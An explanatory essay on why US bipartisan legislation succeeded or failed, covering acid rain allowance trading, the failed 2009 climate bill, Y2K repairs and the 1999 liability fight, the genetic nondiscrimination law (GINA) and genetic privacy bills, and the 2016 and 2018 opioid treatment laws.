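The most direct test of the savings from trading found them to be smaller than forecast. In the published version of their study, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018) modeled how 761 coal-fired units chose their fuel and whether to install scrubbers. They then estimated what those units would have done if each had to meet the same emission rate, with the same total emissions. Compared with that standard, trading saved about $200 million in 2002. Two earlier forecasts had predicted annual savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion once the program was in full operation.

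The difference arose partly because the forecasts assumed tighter limits. Companies were still using up saved allowances in 2002, so emissions were above the long-term cap. Some companies also passed up the cheapest option. Fourteen units installed scrubbers after 1995 that cost $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, when an allowance cost about $160. Chan and colleagues estimate that this added $88 million to costs in 2002. State regulators often let utilities earn a return on money spent on scrubbers, which made scrubbers attractive despite their higher cost.

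Trading also changed who breathed the pollution, because plants in thinly populated parts of the West sold allowances to plants in the more crowded East. The damage to health in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than if every unit had emitted only what its own allowances permitted, and this increase was roughly ten times what trading saved in costs. But the damage was $170 million lower than it would have been under a uniform emission rate. So whether trading was good for health depends on which rule Congress would have adopted instead.

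The market eventually collapsed, though Congress never repealed the 1990 law that created it. The law gave the EPA no power to tighten the cap when evidence of the health damage grew. In 2005 George W. Bush's administration tried to tighten it by regulation, but in 2008 a federal court struck down the rule because it allowed unlimited trading between states. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in one day. Later rules limited pollution state by state, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents.

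### Why Republicans turned against cap and trade

In June 2009 the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions across the economy and let companies trade allowances. The vote was 219–212. 83% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans voted in favor, a party gap of about 79 points. Opponents called it "cap-and-tax." The Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010.

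Republican presidents had done more than anyone to establish pollution trading. Reagan's EPA let refiners trade credits while it phased out leaded gasoline, and the trading saved about $250 million a year. George H. W. Bush signed the acid rain program into law, and George W. Bush chose trading for his own sulfur rules. As late as 2007, John McCain, the next Republican presidential nominee, supported cap and trade for carbon dioxide, as did Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton.

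Schmalensee and Stavins think many conservatives opposed the climate bill because they doubted the danger or disliked the cost, but attacked cap and trade instead of arguing about those objections. By then, party cues had already divided voters over climate change. The attack was also easier to make than it would have been in 1990. The acid rain program covered power plants and cost at most a few billion dollars a year, while the climate bill would have raised the price of most fossil fuels during a deep recession. In early 2009 Obama had also proposed auctioning every allowance, which made the comparison with a tax plausible because the auctions would have raised government revenue.

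The House bill's sponsors tried the side payments that had worked before. They dropped the full auction and planned to give away about 85% of the allowances at first, many of them for the benefit of electricity customers. This helped win over some Democrats from coal and industrial districts, but only a handful of Republicans. Allowances can compensate a company or region for its costs, but they can't protect a member of Congress from primary voters who see the bill as the other party's cause. McCain, for example, moved to the right in 2010 when he faced a primary challenger from the Tea Party, a conservative movement within his party.

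The proposal also came from a different party. In 1990 a Republican president asked a Democratic Congress for something many Democrats already wanted, and Republicans could vote for it to support their president. In 2009 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and a Republican who voted yes would have given Obama a victory.

The 1990 votes can't show how much trading contributed to the bill's support, because the bill also covered many other kinds of pollution. Trading probably made it easier for George H. W. Bush to propose a large cut, and Congress could bargain over the allowances. But a later bill on the same pollutant suggests that trading was not enough to win support from both parties. In 2002 George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have kept trading and greatly tightened the sulfur cap. Most Democrats opposed it, partly because it ignored carbon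 dioxide and relaxed other clean air rules, and it died in a Senate committee in 2005 on a tie vote. Each party has now rejected a cap-and-trade bill from the other. Members seem to have judged these bills mainly by what they would achieve and who proposed them, and the use of trading seems to have persuaded few who objected on either ground.

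## Year 2000 computer repairs: a fixed deadline and a dispute over lawsuits

Congress had to bargain over acid rain because utilities along the Ohio River would pay for controls that mostly benefited people elsewhere. The Year 2000 computer fault, or Y2K, mainly threatened the organizations that owned the faulty computers, so each had its own reason to pay for repairs. From 1998 to 2000, a Republican Congress and a Democratic president worked together on those repairs but fought over who could sue if a computer failed anyway.

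### How the fault worked

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. They expected owners to replace the software long before the shortcut caused trouble, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many owners kept it. A program that finds a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year would treat someone born in 1965 as follows:

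**in 1999: 99 − 65 = 34**

**in 2000: 00 − 65 = −65**

The program might then stop, reject the record or calculate the wrong pension.

Programmers could rewrite every date with four digits or use a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program assigns the century based on a chosen pivot year. With a pivot of 30, it reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999.

A repaired computer could still receive bad data from another one. Suppose a mortgage company uses a pivot of 40 and its bank uses 30. The company sends the bank a record of a loan that ends in 2035, with the year stored as 35, and the bank's computer reads it as 1935. The bank also needs electricity and telephone lines, so a failure at either utility could stop its business even if its own software was perfect. Many people also worried about the chips inside lifts, factory equipment and medical devices, which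 owners couldn't easily inspect.

The calendar set the main date, so everyone knew it in advance. Some failures would occur earlier because many organizations began their 2000 accounting year during 1999. Others might appear only when a program ran its first quarterly or annual report.

### The federal response

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, commissioned a study of the fault in 1996 and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge of federal repairs. In February 1998 Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen. The council set up more than 20 working groups, each pairing a federal agency with an industry's trade associations. The Department of Energy, for example, worked with the associations for electricity, oil and gas.

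In April 1998 the Senate formed the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, with Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, as chair and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, as vice chair. It could not write laws, but it held 35 hearings and sent hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), credits the letters with helping to move the problem from technical staff to senior managers. In the House, Stephen Horn, a California Republican, issued quarterly report cards on how well federal agencies were preparing.

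The government didn't order most companies to make repairs. The committee thought new regulation impractical because time was short and information about a company's progress went out of date almost immediately. Officials relied on companies to tell customers and suppliers what they had fixed, but many companies said little, and some left Y2K out of their reports to investors. A company that said its product was ready could be sued if that turned out to be wrong.

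The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which Clinton signed in October 1998, limited companies' liability for statements they made in good faith. It also eased antitrust law so that competitors could share what they had learned. Congress later used a similar approach to encourage companies to share information about cyberattacks.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The committee cites the Commerce Department's figure of about $100 billion for American government and business combined, and the Office of Management and Budget's figure of $8.34 billion for the federal government. Two research firms put the American total higher, International Data Corporation at $134 billion and Gartner at $150 billion to $225 billion. A *Newsweek* journalist estimated the worldwide cost at $500 billion. Organizations spent some of this money on new computers they would have needed within a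 few years anyway.

### Why the parties stayed together

Officials in 1998 disagreed about how bad Y2K would be, but the fixed deadline meant nobody could propose waiting to find out. Reagan had been able to delay action on acid rain by asking for more research because the government had no date by which it had to decide.

The federal effort could also be temporary, because owners could find and fix almost all the faulty dates in their software, though at great expense. Bennett's committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, so conservatives who disliked permanent new agencies had little to oppose.

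The organizations that stood to lose from a failure paid most of the cost. A Commerce Department report found that the companies most dependent on computers had done the most to protect themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says*. Small businesses and schools did less because they had less at risk. Congress therefore didn't need to offer side payments like the free allowances in the acid rain law.

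Nobody made money from two-digit dates either, so they had no equivalent of the coal industry to defend them. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), John Quiggin, an Australian economist who criticized the repair effort, adds that the public had nobody to blame, since most accounts did not hold the original programmers responsible. Consultants gained from the repairs, but he thinks they took advantage of existing concern and did little lobbying.

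Quiggin instead attributes the agreement to managers' incentives. Managers who argued against a full repair would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if a computer failed. If they overspent and nothing happened, they could say the repairs had worked. If Quiggin is right, the agreement is weaker evidence about the danger than it appears, since people with doubts had good reason to keep quiet.

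He also noticed that people who rejected warnings about climate change mostly did not reject warnings about Y2K. In Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he asked readers for examples of writers who had doubted both before 2000. This informal observation suggests that these skeptics were not simply suspicious of all expert warnings. Taking Y2K seriously did not require them to accept permanent regulation or a cause they associated with the other party.

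### The fight over lawsuits

Lawyers could still benefit from computer failures by representing the victims. By spring 1999, customers had filed more than 80 Y2K lawsuits, and Republicans warned that court judgments could exceed $1 trillion without new limits, according to a trade newsletter's *Y2K update*. A broad coalition of manufacturers, banks, insurers, retailers and computer companies asked Congress to restrict such suits. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the restrictions.

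The dispute over lawsuits was older than Y2K, and each side already had ties to a party. Trial lawyers traditionally donated to Democrats, while business gave more to Republicans. A critic quoted in Time's *Y2K Problem?* accused business groups of using the computer fault to bring in the wider limits on lawsuits they had long wanted. Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the House bill would override state consumer protection laws (Claybrook (1999), in *House Passes Y2K Microsoft/Intel/IBM Immunity Bill*).

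The House passed the bill on May 12, 1999, by 236–190. The party totals in ProPublica's *House Vote 128* show a gap of about 82 points between the parties, slightly wider than on the 2009 climate bill. A Senate committee had also approved a version on a party-line vote of 11–9. Healthcare InfoTech's *Y2K Update* reported that the bill then stalled in the full Senate, first over minimum-wage amendments and later because Democrats wanted to debate gun control before taking it up.

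Clinton threatened to veto the bill. In the June debate (Congressional Record, 1999), one opponent complained that a small business that lost its customer database might be unable to recover the resulting losses, because a database isn't tangible property. Opponents also objected that the bill protected companies that had done nothing to fix their products. They supported an alternative from Senator Kerry of Massachusetts that reserved more of the protection for companies that had identified the problem and warned customers. Both versions gave companies 60 days to fix a fault before a case could proceed, so the two sides disagreed mainly about who deserved protection.

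Negotiators reached a deal with the White House on June 29. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who supported the bill, counted 20 major changes since the Senate committee vote. He said in the debate on the final version that he had insisted on a three-year limit so that the law would not affect other lawsuits for decades (Congressional Record, *Y2K Act*, 1999). The White House denied that the bill was a precedent for wider restrictions (Barr, *Y2K Deal Survives Second Thoughts*, 1999).

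The final law, summarized in Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 196* (1999), did not cover deaths or personal injuries. It capped punitive damages against most small businesses at $250,000 or three times the victim's actual losses, whichever was less. It also moved many large class actions to federal court.

Another rule changed how much a victim could collect from each company. Suppose a shop loses $100,000, and a jury finds a software company 20% responsible and a bankrupt installer 80% responsible. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, the shop could collect the full $100,000 from the software company. Under the 1999 law, the software company generally owed $20,000 plus a limited part of what the installer couldn't pay. Under the compromise, individual consumers suing over a consumer product could still collect a bankrupt defendant's full share from the other defendants.

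Both chambers passed the final version on July 1. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 106th Congress* (1999) lists each senator's vote.

| Vote in 1999 | Tally | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes | Party gap | Bipartisan vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, first version | 236–190 | 28 of 208 (13%) | 208 of 217 (96%) | 82 points | No |
| Senate, final version | 81–18 | 29 of 45 (64%) | 52 of 54 (96%) | 32 points | Yes |
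| House, final version | 404–24 | At least 88% | At least 88% | At most about 12 points | Yes |

Most House Democrats changed their votes between May and July, although the hazard stayed the same. The 20 changes to the bill and the president's decision to drop his veto threat gave them reasons to switch. Democrats also had allies on both sides of the dispute. Clinton and Vice President Gore had supporters in Silicon Valley, and Republicans openly hoped to win over the computer industry. Gore, who was running for president, admitted he was trying to reconcile the industry's interests with those of trial lawyers. Democrats would have had less reason to compromise if the bill's supporters had come only from companies that backed Republicans.

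The compromise didn't satisfy everyone who had worked on the repairs. John Edwards, a North Carolina Democrat and former trial lawyer who sat on Bennett's committee, voted no. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, argued that negotiators had made the bill worse by extending it to "potential" failures, a term he thought could cover almost any technology lawsuit. Clinton signed the bill on July 20 but warned that the government would watch for companies that had done nothing and used the law to escape responsibility (Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

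### Whether the repairs were needed

January 1, 2000, passed quietly. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. Bennett's committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. Koskinen argued in an interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that the calm showed the repairs had worked.

Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted, and his best evidence comes from countries and businesses that did less. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and the country limited its repairs to critical systems. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Those countries had no serious failures, and the many small American businesses that had made few preparations had none either.

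Supporters of the repairs gave several replies. The committee argued that the United States relied more heavily on computers than other countries did, that many countries did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, and that they benefited from American tools and experience. Multinational companies also helped. Motorola, for instance, paid overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bugs' bite wasn't worse*, a news article reposted by the Cult Education Institute. Some organizations postponed the problem by setting their clocks back. In the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said that others abroad were too embarrassed to report failures.

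These replies explain part of the difference. An organisation could hide a faulty payroll out of embarrassment, but not a national power cut. Lower reliance on computers is a plausible explanation for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that Italy could not have caught up so quickly by borrowing American methods if detailed checks of vast numbers of devices had been essential.

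The committee's own figures on chips support him on one point. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips inside equipment to fail. Tests in late 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, or 10 chips in a million instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Organizations that paid to check or replace such equipment probably wasted much of the money, though they couldn't have known this when they started.

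Quiggin argues that they could have known by mid-1999, because many organizations had begun their 2000 accounting year without serious trouble. That was good evidence about accounting software, which works with future dates, but weaker evidence about a power plant's control system, which might not encounter the new year until January 1.

Italy did repair its critical systems, so the comparison with it doesn't show that doing nothing would have been safe. Quiggin himself favored vigorous repairs to critical systems and "fix on failure" for the rest, which means repairing a program only after it breaks. In surveys, more than 70% of companies said they'd had Y2K glitches before January 2000, and the public noticed almost none of them. This suggests the fault was real and widespread but often cheap to fix. The evidence also suggests that a smaller program, concentrated on banks, utilities and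 large government systems, would have been enough, but nobody has shown how much smaller it could have been.

### What happens after a quiet success

If a precaution prevents all the damage, the result looks as if there had been no danger. Ozone scientists can keep measuring chlorine in the atmosphere, but after January 2000 nobody could observe the failures that repairs had prevented. Quiggin reports that many people came to believe the skeptics had been right, though this is his impression and not a measurement of public opinion. Such a belief could make voters less willing to pay for the next precaution.

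Organizations can draw the same lesson about their own safety. *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012), from the risk-governance research body IRGC, describes how managers of complex infrastructure often cut safety margins only because nothing has failed. The lost safety is harder to measure than the savings.

The repairs left many organizations with their first accurate list of the computers they owned, and Bennett's committee wanted to use the new partnerships with industry to protect networks against hackers. But a National Academies case study of the Air Force found little formal effort to apply the Y2K work to computer security, and one group of staff called this a fundamental flaw.

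Agreement between the parties may also have made it harder to learn from Y2K. Both had supported the spending, so neither could embarrass the other by showing it was wasteful, and Quiggin notes that neither the American nor the Australian government published a serious comparison of costs and benefits. They could have collected some of the evidence cheaply by having an agency keep a copy of its unrepaired software, run it on a separate computer with the clock set to January 2000, and record what broke.

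## Genetic discrimination: a law passed before the harm was common

Unlike the Year 2000 fault, genetic discrimination had no deadline. In the mid-1990s only about 300 genetic tests existed, and few employers or insurers used the results. Congress banned genetic discrimination in 2008, with no votes against in the Senate and one in the House. Passing the ban took thirteen years, and a few House leaders kept the bill off the floor for much of that time.

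### What the law forbids and what it leaves out

Title I of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) forbids health insurers to use genetic information when they decide whom to cover and what to charge. Title II forbids employers to use it in hiring, firing and promotion. With some exceptions, neither insurers nor employers may ask for it. Areheart and Roberts (2019) point out in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* that an employer can break the law by asking, even if it never gets an answer.

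GINA defines genetic information as a person's own test results, relatives' test results, and relatives' illnesses. Congress included family history because an employer could use it as a substitute for a test. The law therefore protects a woman whose sister has breast cancer, even if neither has taken a test.

If the woman later develops breast cancer herself, GINA doesn't cover the diagnosis. Disability law may protect her at work, but in 2008 an insurer could refuse to sell her an individual policy because she was ill. Congress largely banned such refusals in the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

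GINA also doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term-care insurance, or to schools, landlords and banks. It covers only deliberate discrimination, so an employer may keep a height requirement that happens to exclude people with a particular gene. States can go further, and California extended its own law to housing and mortgage lending in 2011.

### Thirteen years in Congress

Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, introduced the first bill, which covered only health insurance, in December 1995. In *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (Slaughter, 2013), her account of the campaign, she recalls having to persuade colleagues that the bill had nothing to do with cloning. By mid-1998 more than 200 House members had cosponsored it. She then tried a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee if 218 members sign. It fell short because Republicans who signed would have been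 openly defying their leaders.

Supporters added employers to the bill in 1999. The next year President Clinton banned genetic discrimination against federal employees, and in June 2001 President George W. Bush endorsed a law for everyone else. After the September 11 attacks, Congress turned to homeland security. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* lists the votes that followed, and *Legislative Update (May 2008)* (2008) gives the last House vote.

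| Congress | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 95–0 | No vote, despite 242 cosponsors |
| 2005–06 | 98–0 | No vote, despite 244 cosponsors |
| 2007–08 | 95–0 | 420–3, then 414–1 on the Senate's version |

In the first two of these Congresses, more than half the House signed on to a bill that never got a vote. John Boehner, the Ohio Republican who chaired the education committee, held a hearing on it but did nothing more. Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the energy and commerce committee, blocked it. In 2005 Slaughter let Judy Biggert, an Illinois Republican, take over as lead sponsor. Biggert had the Bush administration's written support, but House leaders still didn't schedule a vote.

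Slaughter blames the Republican leadership and the employers who lobbied it. She wasn't a neutral observer, but the timing supports her account. Democrats took control of the House in January 2007, and the bill passed in April. But both earlier Senate votes took place under Republican majorities, so the obstacle was a few House leaders, not the whole party. This fits Harbridge's finding about leaders' control of the floor.

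The early Senate votes were also easy to cast. No senator voted against the bill in 2005. Slaughter thinks many senators voted yes in those early votes because they knew the bill would fail in the House. After the House passed it, Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, placed a hold that kept it off the Senate floor until 2008.

### What employers and insurers objected to

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of employers against the bill. Its members argued that disability law, health privacy law and state laws already covered the problem, and their lawyer called the bill "a remedy in search of a problem." They focused more on warning about lawsuits than on defending genetic testing at work. An employer might be sued, for example, because its health plan didn't cover treatment for a genetic condition or because it had misfiled a medical record.

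Slaughter's staff negotiated with the Chamber and with insurance lobbyists for years. The final law answered several of their objections:

| Objection | Provision in the law |
|---|---|
| Workers could sue an employer twice, once as employer and once as provider of health insurance | A "firewall" keeps health insurance violations out of employment suits |
| Penalties would differ from those in older discrimination laws | Penalties match comparable ones in the disability and civil rights laws |
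| A worker's chance remark about a sick relative could put the employer in breach | An exception covers information an employer learns inadvertently |
| Customers who knew their own risk could bankrupt some insurers | The law omits life, disability and long-term-care insurance |

The last objection describes what economists call adverse selection. Suppose 1,000 people each buy $100,000 of life insurance for ten years. Ten of them carry a mutation that gives them a 50% chance of dying in that time, and the other 990 have a 1% chance. The insurer can expect 14.9 deaths, so to cover its claims it must charge

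**14.9 × $100,000 ÷ 1,000 = $1,490 per policy**

Now suppose the ten carriers take a test, learn their risk, and each buy five policies, and the law forbids the insurer to ask about the test. The insurer still expects 9.9 deaths among the others, but each of the five expected deaths among carriers now costs it $500,000. Claims rise to $3.49 million on 1,040 policies, and the price per policy more than doubles, to about $3,360. Some healthy customers would then drop out, raising the price again. Health insurance is less vulnerable to this problem because patients use it gradually and can't increase the payout by buying more policies.

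Coburn wanted stronger protection from lawsuits too, and he worried that the bill might not cover embryos and fetuses. Supporters in both parties thought it already did. He lifted his hold after changes that were "relatively minor," according to *House Sends Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) to President* (2008), from Nancy Pelosi's office.

### Why almost everyone voted yes

Almost everyone carries some genetic risk, so the law didn't help one party's voters at the expense of the other's. Its supporters could have campaigned on the history of sickle cell testing, which employers and insurers used in the 1970s to discriminate against Black Americans, but that might have revived older disputes about race. The bill's sponsors instead had an argument for each party. Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it the first major civil rights bill of the new century, according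 to the Associated Press' *Senate passes genetic discrimination bill* (2008). Biggert talked about sharing in the benefits of genetic research.

The ban also cost companies little, since few depended on the practice. There were real cases. In 2000, a railroad worker discovered that his employer had secretly tested employees for a genetic tendency to carpal tunnel syndrome. But Areheart and Roberts found no reported cases under the 34 state laws that came before GINA. Olympia Snowe, the Maine Republican who sponsored the Senate bill, said Congress was acting "to prevent discrimination before it has taken firm hold." On acid rain, by contrast, Congress had to deal with mines and power plants that already depended on high-sulfur coal. Still, employers fought GINA for years, which suggests that even a ban on a rare practice can meet strong opposition if it creates a new reason to sue.

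Some businesses wanted the law. Fear of discrimination was keeping patients away from tests and research. Workplace Fairness' *A Bill For People With D.N.A* reports that Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, said a third of eligible people in three cancer studies refused to take part after hearing that no federal law protected them. Biotechnology companies such as Genzyme and Affymetrix supported the bill alongside patient groups and doctors, so a Republican could vote for it without siding against business in general.

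None of this explains why the House didn't vote until 2007. Shared genetic risk, the rarity of the practice and the researchers' worries were all present years earlier. The concession that left out life, disability and long-term-care insurance also came earlier, and Slaughter dates it to the Congresses of 2001–04.

The law's narrow scope therefore wasn't enough to get it passed, though it probably helped make the votes nearly unanimous. Areheart and Roberts believe that a broader bill would not have had enough support in Congress, but Congress never voted on one, so their view can't be tested. Republicans have supported wider protection in at least one state. In 2020 Florida's Republican legislature barred life, disability and long-term-care insurers from using genetic test results to deny or price coverage.

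### What the law has done

Areheart and Roberts read 184 federal court decisions on GINA claims from November 2009 to June 2018. Most of the claims had little to do with genetics. They found 48 cases with a plausible claim, and no worker in those cases alleged discrimination over the results of a genetic test. Workers got a favorable ruling in 12 of the 48, and seven of those rulings were procedural or left the claim undecided.

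The law has been more useful for protecting privacy. Workers did best in cases where an employer had asked for their family's medical history. In one unusual case, a company made employees give DNA samples to find out who was defecating in its warehouse. The company took no action against them based on the results, but a jury awarded the workers $2.2 million.

Complaints of genetic discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces job discrimination law, rose from 201 in 2010 to 333 in both 2013 and 2014, then fell to 206 in 2017. The numbers may be low because the law deterred employers, because few employers wanted to discriminate anyway, or because victims didn't know they could complain. The lack of cases under the earlier state laws makes the second explanation the most plausible. Court records contain almost no evidence about health insurers,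 because Title I gives individuals no general right to sue.

Congress also hoped the law would reassure patients, but few of them know about it. In a 2011 survey, 16% of Americans were aware that it existed. *Correction*, by Lenartz, Scherer and colleagues, gives corrected results from a survey taken more than a decade after the law passed. In that survey, 16.2% of respondents claimed to know the law well, but 92.6% of that group didn't know that it excludes life, disability and long-term-care insurance. Respondents were still relatively likely to refuse a test because of worries about jobs and health insurance, which the law does cover.

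Medical testing barely grew in the law's first decade, according to Areheart and Roberts. *Trends in awareness and uptake of genetic testing* reports that the share of Americans who have had a genetic test later rose from 21.4% in 2020 to 35.6% in 2022. Home testing kits probably explain more of that increase than the law does, since most people haven't heard of it.

### The dispute over wellness programs

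GINA lets employers collect genetic information through workplace wellness programs, which offer health checks and advice, if workers take part voluntarily. The parties later disagreed about whether a program is voluntary if refusing costs money. In 2016 the EEOC allowed employers to offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of health coverage to workers and spouses who shared medical information. It allowed no reward for a spouse's genetic test results or for information about children's illnesses. AARP, which represents older Americans, challenged the rules, and a federal judge struck down the 30% limit because the agency hadn't adequately explained it.

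In March 2017 the House education committee took up a Republican bill that would have loosened GINA's limits on these programs, letting employers charge workers more for refusing to share family medical histories or genetic information. The committee approved it 22–17, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against. Ten years earlier the same committee had approved GINA by voice vote.

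The split fits the theory that parties divide once companies have to comply with a law. But the bill also relied on wellness rules in the Affordable Care Act, which Republicans were trying to repeal that same month, so the committee may have been continuing the older dispute over that act. The full House never voted on the bill.

### After the 23andMe bankruptcy

GINA restricts what employers and health insurers do with genetic data, but not what testing companies do with it. In March 2025 the testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, and its customers' DNA data went up for sale. A nonprofit founded by Anne Wojcicki, a 23andMe co-founder, bought the data. California tried to stop the sale because customers hadn't consented, but two courts ruled against the state. In October 2026 the state agreed to a $6 million settlement covering the sale and a 2023 data breach that affected nearly 7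 million people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *23andMe to pay $6 million to settle allegations* (2026).

Two months after the bankruptcy filing, Republican senators John Cornyn and Chuck Grassley and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2025). The bill uses GINA's definition of genetic information. It would require a bankrupt company to notify customers and get their written consent before selling their data, and to delete whatever it doesn't sell. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, introduced a House version. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* still listed the Senate bill as introduced.

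Another bill, from Republican Bill Cassidy and Democrat Gary Peters, would let consumers have their genomic data deleted. The two senators first introduced it in late 2024, before the bankruptcy, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces Genomic Data Protection Act*.

GINA's history shows that a bill with sponsors from both parties may still not get a vote. The bankruptcy bill would also cost creditors and investors money. Lawfare gives the argument against it, which is that restrictions on selling genetic data would make the data less valuable and could force some companies to close instead of reorganizing.

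States have moved faster, with more than a dozen passing consumer genetic privacy laws since 2020. *RI Takes Lead on Genetic Data Privacy* (Castro, 2026) reports that Rhode Island's Senate approved such a bill 37–0 in May 2026. Ancestry.com, which sells DNA tests, and the state's American Civil Liberties Union both supported the bill.

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, has proposed a broader bill that would also protect residents from insurers' use of their DNA, according to DoingItLocal's *Attorney General Tong Submits Testimony in Support of Genetic Privacy Legislation* (2026). If it covers life insurance, legislators will have to deal with customers who know their own genetic risk, the problem Slaughter's negotiators left for a later law.

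## Opioid addiction: treating users as patients

Congress banned genetic discrimination before it had harmed many people, but acted late on opioids. Overdose deaths had been rising for about two decades when Congress passed its first broad law on opioid addiction in 2016. Large majorities of both parties voted for that law and for a bigger one in 2018. In both laws, Congress treated people with an addiction mainly as patients, whereas in the 1980s equally large majorities had voted for long prison terms for crack cocaine offenses.

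### From pills to fentanyl

Opioids relieve pain by acting on the same receptors in the brain as morphine. The opioid crisis counts as a technological hazard because it began with a product that a company designed, regulators approved and doctors prescribed. In 1996 Purdue Pharma started selling OxyContin, a pill that releases the opioid oxycodone over about 12 hours. According to the original label, this slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. But crushing the pill released the full dose at once, and some patients who took it as directed also became addicted.

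In 2010 Purdue switched to a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush, and some users moved to heroin. A few years later traffickers began selling illegally made fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that hospitals have used since the 1960s and that is about 50 times as strong as heroin.

Overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at nearly 110,000 in 2022 and fell 27% in 2024, the largest one-year decline on record, according to Fortune (2026). SHADAC, a health data center, found that the death rate from fentanyl and similar drugs fell 37.1% between 2022 and 2024. The CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) provisionally estimates 81,313 deaths from all drugs in 2024 and 69,973 in 2025. Deaths involving opioids fell from 55,296 to 44,564, accounting for most of the decline. In the year ending March 2026, which overlaps with most of 2025, total deaths were 12%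 lower than in the previous 12 months, but they rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

### The laws and the votes

The Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act of 2016 created grants for treatment and for wider use of naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose. It also let nurse practitioners and physician assistants prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. The act authorized spending but provided no money, and Republicans rejected Democrats' attempts to add some. Nearly all Democrats voted for the law anyway. That December, Congress provided $1 billion over two years in a separate law.

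The SUPPORT Act of 2018 went further by requiring state Medicaid programs, which insure people with low incomes, to cover medicines for opioid addiction, and by extending Medicare to methadone clinics. It also required the Postal Service to collect electronic data on packages from abroad, because buyers were ordering fentanyl by mail. Authorization for many of its programs expired in September 2023, and despite broad agreement, Congress did not renew them until 2025.

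| Vote | Tally | Party gap | Bipartisan vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery act, House, July 2016 | 407–5 | At most about 3 points | Yes |
| Recovery act, Senate, July 2016 | 92–2 | At most about 5 points | Yes |
| SUPPORT Act, House, September 2018 | 393–8 | At most about 5 points | Yes |
| SUPPORT Act, Senate, October 2018 | 98–1 | At most about 2 points | Yes |
| SUPPORT Act renewal, House, June 2025 | 366–57 | At most about 28 points | Yes |
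| HALT Fentanyl Act, House, February 2025 | 312–108 | 52 points | No |
| HALT Fentanyl Act, Senate, March 2025 | 84–16 | At most about 34 points | Yes |

The upper limits assume that every no vote came from one party. The Senate passed the 2025 renewal without a recorded vote. In the House, some Democrats objected that the Trump administration was cutting the staff of the agencies that would run the programs.

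### What the disease frame claims

In the disease frame, addiction is a chronic disorder. Repeated use changes how the brain responds to reward and stress, and the body comes to need the drug to avoid withdrawal. A person may therefore keep using the drug despite wanting to stop, and a relapse is a symptom to treat. Methadone and buprenorphine act on the same receptors as heroin but more slowly and steadily, so they prevent withdrawal without the same high.

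Officials changed their vocabulary to match, avoiding words such as "addicts" and speaking of "persons who inject drugs" or "opioid misusers," according to Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute.

Treating users as patients shifts blame from them to the disorder, and then to whoever supplied the drug. This is easiest when a doctor wrote the first prescription. In a 2017 poll, 69% of Americans said they could understand how someone becomes addicted to opioids by accident.

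Many people still blame users. *How the Identity of Substance Users Shapes Public Opinion on Opioid Policy* (de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 3,112 adults in which 52% agreed that people addicted to opioids were to blame for their addiction. Those who agreed were 17 points less likely to support more spending on treatment.

### Crack cocaine and opioids

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, which set a five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine, passed the House 392–16 and the Senate 97–2. The parties could therefore agree on punishing drug offenders as readily as on treating them. Viewing addiction as a disease may explain which remedy Congress chose for opioids, but a drug law can win both parties' support without it.

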